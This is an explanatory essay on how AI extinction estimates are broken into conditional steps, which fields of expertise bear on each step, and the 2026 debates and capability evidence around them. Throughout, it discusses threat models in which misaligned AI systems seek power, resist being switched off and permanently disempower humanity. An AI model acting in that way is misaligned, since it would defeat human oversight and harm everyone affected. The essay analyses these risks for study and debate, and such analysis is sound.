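# Which fields of knowledge bear on which steps of an AI extinction estimate

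## How an extinction estimate is broken into steps

An AI extinction estimate is someone's probability that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have published many such estimates, often called p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The worry behind most of them is roughly that developers may build AI systems that outdo people at the things that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. If those systems pursue objectives that nobody intended, people may no longer be able to correct them or switch them off. There are no past cases to count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) either. Each figure is one person's judgement about many uncertain things at once.

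A single figure, such as "10%", is therefore hard to interpret. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that between 41% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, depending on the wording of the question, put more than a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For one wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so the same answers can produce two quite different headlines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), 10% is the median AI expert's probability of a different event: an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive. The estimate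 also assumes rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the median falls to 2% if progress is slow.

Two forecasters who agree on the event and the date can still reach 10% for different reasons. The first may be nearly sure that powerful AI will arrive and fairly confident that it will be safe. The second may doubt that it will arrive but expect disaster if it does. A breakthrough in chip manufacturing should raise the second forecaster's estimate a lot and the first's very little, a difference that nobody could predict from the 10% figures alone.

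A decomposition splits extinction from AI into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the results. It also lets us ask whose knowledge is relevant to each step. An expert on chips may know a lot about whether powerful AI will arrive but nothing in particular about whether governments could contain it.

### Conditional probability and the multiplication rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim assuming another is true. Suppose a traveller changing planes in Frankfurt wants to know how likely she is to spend the night in the terminal. That happens only if her first flight arrives late, she misses her connection, and no later flight has a free seat. Say the chance of a late arrival is 30%, the chance that she misses her connection if she arrives late is 50%, and the chance that there is no free seat if both of those happen is 40%. The chance that all three happen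 is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6%.

In general, for any claims A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". People sometimes object that multiplying in this way treats the steps as independent of one another. It does not. The rule holds however strongly the claims are connected, provided that each number supposes all the earlier claims to be true.

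The estimate goes wrong if a step's probability leaves out the supposition. If our traveller misses only 2% of her connections when the first flight is on time, her overall chance of missing the connection is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 16%. That figure is correct, but using it in place of the 50%, which supposes that the first flight is late, lowers the answer from 6% to 2%.

The traveller could get her three numbers from the airline's punctuality records, someone who knows how long the walk between gates takes, and the booking desk. None of the numbers requires expertise in the other two subjects. But the booking desk needs to know what conditions to assume, because seats go quickly on a night when a storm has delayed half the flights in Europe, and the figure for an ordinary evening would be no use to her.

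### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he made public in April 2021. He calls his six steps premises and asks whether all of them will come true by 2070.

The steps concern what Carlsmith calls an APS system, named for its three properties. It has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.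 AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it writes the plan to further some objective of its own. Carlsmith deliberately required less than "human-level AI" because he wanted a definition that covers every dangerous system, even if it also covers some harmless ones.

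The first step in the chain is whether it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability at 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion as of early 2021.

People do not build everything they can, so the second step is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this 80%. He expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. He also thought training might produce both properties whether or not developers wanted them. He assigned most of the other 20% to the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the same work.

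The third step is about misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if its objectives lead it to act in ways its makers did not intend. The misaligned behaviour that worries Carlsmith is power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction as a means to some other objective. He gave a 40% probability that it will be much harder to build an APS system that would not seek power in unintended ways, in any situation it actually encounters, than to build one that would but still looks attractive to deploy. This claim is about relative difficulty and does not imply that safe APS systems are impossible. One reason for a higher estimate is that machine learning searches for systems that score well on some measure, and developers neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives of the system they end up with. Reasons for a lower estimate are that developers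 might train hard against whatever power-seeking they can observe, ordinary testing should expose many problems before release, and companies have their own reasons, such as lawsuits and personal danger, to keep a system they distrust off the market.

Carlsmith's fourth step is that some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. He gave this a 65% probability because developers differ widely in caution, those who hold back risk falling behind, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He gave a 35% chance that the world would avoid such damage, partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller incidents that would alert people while there was still time to respond.

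The fifth step is that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he saw a very big difference between that and humanity losing control for good. Still, a world where the first four steps had come true would already be in dire trouble, and he was far from certain that it would recover.

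The remaining step is whether such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave this a 95% probability but said he had not thought about it very much.

| Step, supposing all earlier steps | Carlsmith's credence (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
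| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six steps. He left out other routes, such as people deliberately using AI to do terrible things. When he used low and high guesses for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he warned that estimates with many steps can introduce errors of their own.

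In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new credences for the six steps. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and left his other credences unchanged, his total would have risen to 7.9%. Certainty about the incentives as well would have brought it to 9.9%. So unless he was relying on scenarios outside the six steps, he must have raised his credence in at least one of the later steps, which concern how hard alignment is, how much damage misaligned systems would do, whether humanity could recover, and how bad it would be if it did not. Doubling either of the 40% steps would have been enough. The new total doesn't show which of these credences changed, and each change would rest on different evidence.

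His later statements are even harder to break into steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), an essay about his move to one of the leading AI companies, Carlsmith writes that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gives no date for this and does not divide the figure into steps.

### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

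Carlsmith's chain ends in existential catastrophe, although people often quote his figure as the probability of extinction. Extinction is the death of every human being. Disempowerment is the permanent loss by nearly all of humanity of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe is broader and depends more on a judgement of value. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith loosens Ord's definition to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

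Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe on any ordinary view, but disempowerment counts only if the future that follows is much worse than the one people could otherwise have had. Carlsmith needs a sixth step for this reason. Someone might reject that step because they expect very intelligent systems to converge on good objectives, or because they think the systems' own experiences could make the future valuable. Carlsmith doubts the first idea and does not explore the second in depth, but neither is about how machine learning works.

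*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also separates these outcomes, and adds an irreversible collapse of civilisation that leaves some people alive. It notes that permanently disempowered people might go on living in material prosperity. Anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why nobody would survive, given that people live all over the globe in very different circumstances and some may adapt even to extreme disruption.

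To get an extinction estimate out of Carlsmith's chain, then, one needs a further number: the probability that everyone dies, given that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. He does not supply it. The number attaches to the fifth step, where the running product stands at 5.4%. If it were 10%, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 0.5%. If it were 90%, the chance would be 4.9%. A reader could accept every one of Carlsmith's 2021 credences and still land anywhere between those two figures, or outside them. (The deaths need not come after the loss of control. Carlsmith lists extinction among the ways in which AI systems might disempower people in the first place.)

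### Other ways to make the cut

An estimate doesn't have to use six steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith rebuilds his argument with three: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones (35%), and misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The agreement with his six-step estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because he says he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

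Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the cut in different places. They are economists, and their starting point is transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They use four probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over: AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
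- p₃ is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals are misaligned with long-run human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI which takes over with good goals is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct those goals when they later turn out to be mistaken or harmful.

The four do not simply multiply together, because there are two roads to disaster. Either the AI is misaligned from the start, or it starts out aligned and goes wrong later. Growiec and Prettner work out the probability of each road and add them:

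p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the roads from overlapping, since an AI can only go wrong later if it was not wrong already.

People with very different views of the future can get the same total from this formula. Consider two hypothetical forecasters with made-up figures. The first is agnostic and assigns 50% to each of the four probabilities, which gives 0.125 for the first route plus 0.0625 for the second, or about 19%.

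The other is an optimist about alignment, who puts 90% on arrival and 90% on takeover, but only 15% on misalignment and 10% on a later failure. Misalignment and takeover contribute 12.2% and a later failure 6.9%, for a total of 19%. The two people have nearly the same total but disagree about the steps, so their estimates would diverge if transformative AI arrived. The agnostic's would double to 37.5%, while the optimist's would rise only to 21%.

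The order of events also differs from Carlsmith's. In his chain, misaligned systems take power from people. In Growiec and Prettner's tree, the takeover comes first, perhaps because firms hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, and alignment then determines whether the outcome is good. Their best outcome, an economic boom they call cornucopia, therefore follows an AI takeover that they expect to be irreversible. By the definition given above, that is disempowerment without catastrophe. The difference affects the choice of experts too, because whether competition will push people to give up control is a question for economists. Growiec and Prettner give this step its own probability, whereas in Carlsmith's chain competition is one of many influences on several steps.

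Growiec and Prettner note in a footnote that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, but their formula covers extinction or permanent disempowerment. A total calculated from it is therefore not the probability of extinction alone.

### Which fields might bear on which step

Carlsmith's six steps, with extinction added as a seventh row, are detailed enough that we can ask which fields could change the number for each step. The assignments below are a hypothesis based on what each step claims, not yet on what any field has found. Machine learning appears in the first five rows, though other fields take up more and more of each row, and it is missing from the last two. If this pattern holds, researchers who build AI systems have special knowledge of some steps but only an educated amateur's opinion about the rest.

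| Step | Fields that might change its probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes feasible | Machine learning; chip engineering; economics of investment and energy |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Machine learning; economics; military strategy |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | Machine learning, especially alignment research; philosophy of agency; the study of how organisations judge risk |
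| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | Machine learning; safety engineering; computer security; law and regulation; economics of competition |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses control | Computer security; political science and international relations; military studies; economics; machine learning, on how fast capabilities grow |
| 6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | Ethics; philosophy of mind |
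| Added step: everyone dies | Biology and epidemiology; food and climate science; research on nuclear war; demography and the history of disasters |

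## What makes a field relevant to a step

A field is relevant to a step if one of its possible findings would change that step's conditional probability. Write S for the step, H for the supposition that all the earlier steps have come true, and E for a finding. The field is relevant if it could produce some E for which

P(S | H and E) ≠ P(S | H).

A field can be relevant to a step even if it has discovered nothing about it yet, because the finding only has to be possible. For example, Carlsmith gave 40% to his fifth step, permanent disempowerment. Suppose a reader shares that estimate, and political scientists are about to report how quickly rival governments cooperate in an emergency. She thinks there is a 25% chance they will find that governments nearly always cooperate too late, which would raise her estimate to 70%. If they find anything else, she must lower it to 30%, because 0.25 ×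 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40. Political science is therefore relevant to this step. Almost any field could change the estimate for almost any step by a tiny amount, so it is more useful to ask how large a change a field could make and how likely that change is.

A field's relevance to a step also depends on the supposition H. Cheaper chips bear on Carlsmith's first step but not on his sixth, where H is that very capable AI systems exist and have already taken control.

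Nobody can apply the test to a step that is too vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, borrows a formula from risk analysis, in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In discussions of AI extinction, the exposure is clearly everybody, but the hazard is usually just "AI", which Benthall thinks is far too imprecise. A virologist can say which findings would make an engineered virus more or less likely to kill everyone, but she can't do the same for "AI".

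### A virologist and a reactor engineer

Suppose a new virus is spreading between people in one city, and a government asks a virologist how likely it is to kill more than a million people within a year. Virology easily passes the test, because the probability goes up if people turn out to be infectious before they have symptoms. But the probability also depends on whether people stay at home when told to and how fast factories can make a vaccine. If she answers with a single number, it will be based partly on her impressions of politicians and the public.

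Suppose a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, and someone asks a reactor engineer whether the nearby town will get everybody out in time. Her field is relevant by the test, even though the question already supposes the release. The evacuation depends greatly on whether the town has two hours' warning or two days', and it takes an engineer to work that out. Once she has told the emergency planners, she knows no more than anyone else about the rest of the problem, such as organizing buses or dealing with people who won't leave without their animals.

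Specialists can easily overlook a relevant field because of how they frame a problem. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists advised the sheep farmers there. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) recount in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep live on those hills and where the rainwater goes, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) trace the mistake to the scientists' framing of the problem, which was roughly how radioactive isotopes decay and interact with soil and plants. If the scientists had asked about sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers' knowledge would have been plainly relevant, whether or not they had degrees.

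### Relevant knowledge and forecasting skill

A field's relevance depends on what its researchers could find out, and does not guarantee that they forecast well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced neonatal nurses meet both conditions, and some can recognize a dangerous infection in a baby before a blood test detects it. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because any reliable public clue to a share's future price would already be reflected in its current price. In both cases, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is accurate.

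Distant political events fail the first condition too. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's large 2005 study of long-range political forecasts, in which highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they consider impossible, rather than to any stupidity in the experts.

Kahneman and Klein also observe that most professionals have what they call fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some parts of the job and little at others. Auditors may be good with unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. The same is probably true in machine learning. A researcher who trains models every week soon finds out whether her hunches about training were right, but she gets no such feedback on whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time. Because they are writing about intuition,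 their criticism applies only partly to an estimate that someone reasons out from evidence. But an argument about humanity losing control of AI usually contains several numbers that its author had to estimate by intuition.

The skill can also exist without the knowledge. Superforecasters are selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts and usually have no special knowledge of the subject. A superforecaster might weigh a virologist's findings better than the virologist does, despite being unable to produce such findings.

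### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans say that anyone choosing experts has two judgements to make, in order: which fields matter, and who is an expert in them. They admit to having almost nothing to say about the first, which is where a test of relevance is useful. For the second they offer a classification that began with their own work as sociologists visiting laboratories:

- Contributory expertise is enough knowledge and skill to contribute to the field itself.
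- Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do the work, without being able to do it.
- Referred expertise is experience of contributing to one field, applied at one remove in another. Collins and Evans developed the idea to explain how managers can run large scientific projects outside their own speciality.

Scholars disagree about how much referred expertise is worth. Collins and Evans think that people have often exaggerated the authority of scientists outside their own specialisms. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World reviewer replies that a physicist from a neighbouring field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who can talk fluently about them. Collins and colleagues later added that technical experience from one field helps in another only if the newcomer has learned enough to talk properly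 with the specialists there. On that view, an AI researcher's statistical training may help her with epidemiology, but only after she has spent a good deal of time with epidemiologists.

Knowing the argument for AI extinction is different from having expertise that bears on its steps. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a page of notes on the sociologists' later work, puts "beer-mat knowledge" at the bottom of the scale of expertise, with the example that knowing how a bishop moves doesn't make anyone a chess player. Someone may be able to recite all of Carlsmith's steps but unable to judge any finding that would change one of them. A vaccine researcher who has never heard of p(doom) may have such a finding.

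Being outside a field can even make people overconfident about it. Collins and Evans report that scientists just outside a dispute tend to become certain sooner than the scientists inside it, because the outsiders hear only condensed accounts. AI researchers may therefore be surer than biologists about what an engineered virus could do, and biologists may be surer than AI researchers about what AI systems will never do. A review of Collins and Evans's book in American Scientist objects that their scheme works when one speciality is clearly the right one, but less well when many specialities compete over the same problem. This objection applies to AI extinction because many specialities compete over it.

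### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase to describe experts passing judgement on matters outside their field. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and that trespassers lack one or both.

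Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of whether AI will kill everyone is at least as hybridized.

Ballantyne thinks that an expert who notices she is trespassing should usually either learn the other field or narrow her question to one inside her own. He also allows her to make conditional claims, such as "if the other field shows this, then that follows", which don't count as trespassing. Splitting an extinction estimate into steps makes it possible to narrow the question in this way. An alignment researcher can estimate how likely a system is to be misaligned if somebody builds it, and leave the rest to others. But this works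 only if the narrower question belongs to her field, and most of Carlsmith's steps still draw on several fields.

According to Ballantyne, trespassers have three defences: the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, their own field's evidence already settles the question, or their skills carry over. He believes that they seldom have good reason to accept any of these. To use the first, an expert would have to show that the other field fails the test of relevance, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what it has found. He spends the most time on the third because he expects it to be among the most popular. Research on learning suggests that skills transfer poorly, and that people sometimes apply them where they don't fit. In one study, about three quarters of schoolchildren gave a number when told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was.

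In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he is not an expert, and because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. Ballantyne's view allows this, since he distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it. Gowers also thinks that mathematicians' training suits them to the subject. This is the claim that skills carry over, and only results can confirm it. But Gowers is claiming only that mathematicians can contribute, which is much weaker than claiming they can judge the whole risk.

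Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think trespassers can defend themselves by pointing to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they also require trespassers to know how and to whom to defer. An AI researcher who relied on biologists for the biology might then be entitled to an overall estimate she could not have produced alone.

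### The dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives, and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called this figure "not unreasonable". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton had told CNN a month earlier that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Hinton's own guess was between 10% and 20%.

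Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, was appalled. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, points out that Coxon spoke of attacks on critical infrastructure and of bioweapons that could cause extinction, but is not an expert on infrastructure, on bioweapons or on extinction. With some help from other critics, the objection runs like this:

1. AI can kill everyone only if certain things happen outside machine learning, such as the release of a weapon that nobody survives.
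2. Coxon and Hubinger are not experts on those things.
3. Someone who lacks expertise on a necessary step has no good basis for a probability of the whole.
4. The public takes a number from an AI researcher to be an expert's estimate.
5. So AI researchers should not publish such numbers, and nobody should give them special weight.

The claim that events outside machine learning matter is hard to dispute. Findings about viruses or power grids would change the probability that everybody dies, and Hubinger's job does not involve producing them. The claim about the two men's expertise also looks right. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, extends it from Coxon to Hubinger, and says that people who make claims about extinction risk often know alignment but lack broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail. But neither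 Cantrill nor Gold shows where Hubinger got his number. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that nobody seemed curious about this. He was right to raise the question, because a figure Hubinger had built from specialists' estimates would deserve more attention than a hunch.

For the same reason, the third premise is too strong as it stands, because people can rely on others for knowledge they lack. It does count against a claim of "more than 10%", which needs support at every step. If Carlsmith's first five steps and the step from disempowerment to everyone's death all had the same probability, each would have to be above about 68% for their product to exceed 10%. Expertise in alignment can't justify the figure for the last step, and if that figure were close to zero, the product would be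 too.

Ball returns to public trust in a later article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. He says the problem "cuts both ways", so it applies to optimistic forecasts as well. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, he too is speaking about a field in which others do the work. Ball reports that drug developers are not impressed.

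Defenders of Hubinger can make the same objection to confident dismissal. Cantrill calls building computers his narrow domain, and argues from it that engineering requires action in the physical world, that robots cannot yet do what an extinction scenario would need, and that machines have only the physical powers people give them. Experience with hardware is good evidence of how difficult physical engineering is. But how good robots will be in ten years is a question for roboticists, and whether an AI system could trick or pay people to do the physical work is a question for security specialists and social scientists. So by the standard he applies to Coxon, Cantrill isn't entitled to be confident either.

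An expert on one step can sometimes justify a low total alone, though not a high one, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If a biologist could show that the last step had a probability below 1%, the total would be below 1% whatever happened in AI. She would need to show that every route to extinction passes through her step, and that her figure holds assuming very capable AI systems have already defeated humanity's attempts to control them, but most confident dismissals of the risk show neither.

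A lack of expertise also doesn't make a claim false. Ballantyne points out that learning that someone has trespassed is evidence about how they formed a belief, not direct evidence about whether the belief is true. Cantrill appeals to Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which is a fair reason not to accept 10% on Hubinger's word, but not a reason to think the probability is tiny. A reader who rejects Hubinger's number should return to what she believed before hearing it.

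Gold also argues that AI researchers should warn people without making up probabilities, because no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Epidemiologists who made forecasts about COVID, by contrast, had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and biological mechanisms that others had tested. If this argument is right, it counts equally against a panel containing every relevant specialist. But its premise is correct only about the whole event, not about every part of it, since epidemiologists know just as much about outbreaks when an AI system has helped to cause one. Dropping the number also helps little, because calling a risk "serious", as Gold does, is still a judgement about how likely it is, and one that is harder to check. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can be useful for comparing and revising beliefs, but he objects when they are published by people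 whom the public will mistake for authorities. Hubinger could have partly answered that objection with a sentence saying which steps he knew about.

Coxon's statements need sorting in the same way. Collins and colleagues note that a whistle-blower without technical expertise can contribute to a technical debate by revealing that people are not doing their work honestly or properly. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is well placed to report how they behave and what his colleagues believe. He has no such advantage when he says that no other human activity is as dangerous, because that comparison includes nuclear weapons and research on viruses.

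### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how far "AI experts" share a field. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

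Many of those surveyed did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it underlies much of the worry about power-seeking. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Safety researchers, for their part, were somewhat less familiar with the more difficult machine learning concepts.

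The groups also disagreed about the statements. These are their average scores, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AI that beats the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
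| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups are closest on self-preservation, which is mostly a question about what training produces. They are much further apart on whether people could turn off a badly behaved AI, which depends partly on computer security and on how organisations react in a crisis. Some of the disagreement among AI researchers may therefore be about matters on which none of them is an expert. This evidence is limited because there were about ten safety researchers at most, and the answers about existing methods predate the advances of 2026.

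Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Only about 10% of those invited took part, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented.

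As a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each person one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked about the nine statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years in a field might do. Still, if people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one might have expected a good summary of those arguments to move them more than a news article did.

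## Whether capable AI agents will be built

The academics in Field's survey mostly doubted that existing machine learning methods could produce an AI that beats the best human scientists. That is a technical doubt about whether APS systems are possible. Carlsmith's first step also requires them to be affordable, which depends on chips, electricity and investors. His second step is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. This depends partly on a technical question, whether valuable work needs an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts in pursuit of a goal. It also depends on who will pay for agents and who will feel forced to use them because a rival does. Those are questions for economists, and for political scientists when the rivals are states.

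For the first step, Carlsmith relied on forecasts available in April 2021. One was Ajeya Cotra's model, which extrapolates trends in machine learning using the human brain as a benchmark, and which gave "transformative" AI a more than 65% chance of arriving by 2070. Another was the median forecast on the site Metaculus, which put the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, in 2038. His forecasting period has 44 years left, and companies already sell some of what he had to guess at.

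### What the systems can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Anthropic's November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports 41.3% for the model's successor.

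Some of this rise came from the setup around the model. In the July test, a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, three times its competitors' limit. This hardly matters for Carlsmith's first step, because his definition allows an APS system to consist of many smaller systems working together. The kind of work matters more. Completing a long project is good evidence that an agent can plan, but most of these projects test skills, such as video animation, that give little power to whoever has them.

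The evidence is uneven on tasks that do bring power. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Anthropic says that, before going on sale, its newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. Yet the same model would struggle to keep an office job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the two best models an average score of 65%. A few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.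 In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which he notes excludes most actual jobs.

An APS system has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, well enough to automate those tasks almost completely, but it doesn't have to be a good all-round employee. AI may have reached this level in parts of mathematics. It has not reached it in scientific research as a whole, since Epoch still needs its human researchers.

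The remaining property is strategic awareness. A system passes Carlsmith's test if it can work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people switching it off, and if it uses that understanding in its plans. Any leading chatbot can discuss both scenarios. Carlsmith half expected this, since he thought it would be hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation while training it on text from the internet. It is less clear whether agents act on this knowledge, a question that belongs with the evidence on misalignment.

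So the first step isn't certain yet. But anyone who still gives it 65% needs an obstacle that could last until 2070.

### Chips and prices

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, it would still grow nearly a hundredfold in five years. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). This was largely because of newer chips, and Epoch expects that growth to slow too.

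Growiec and Prettner list several obstacles that could hold AI back, including energy supply, the quality of the electricity grid, cooling, and limits on how small chips can get. Their model assumes, but does not show, that enough investment would overcome these obstacles, so an electrical engineer could still overturn that assumption. Evidence that the grid can't keep up would lower the probability of powerful agents by 2030 a good deal, but it would take a much more persistent obstacle to do the same for 2070.

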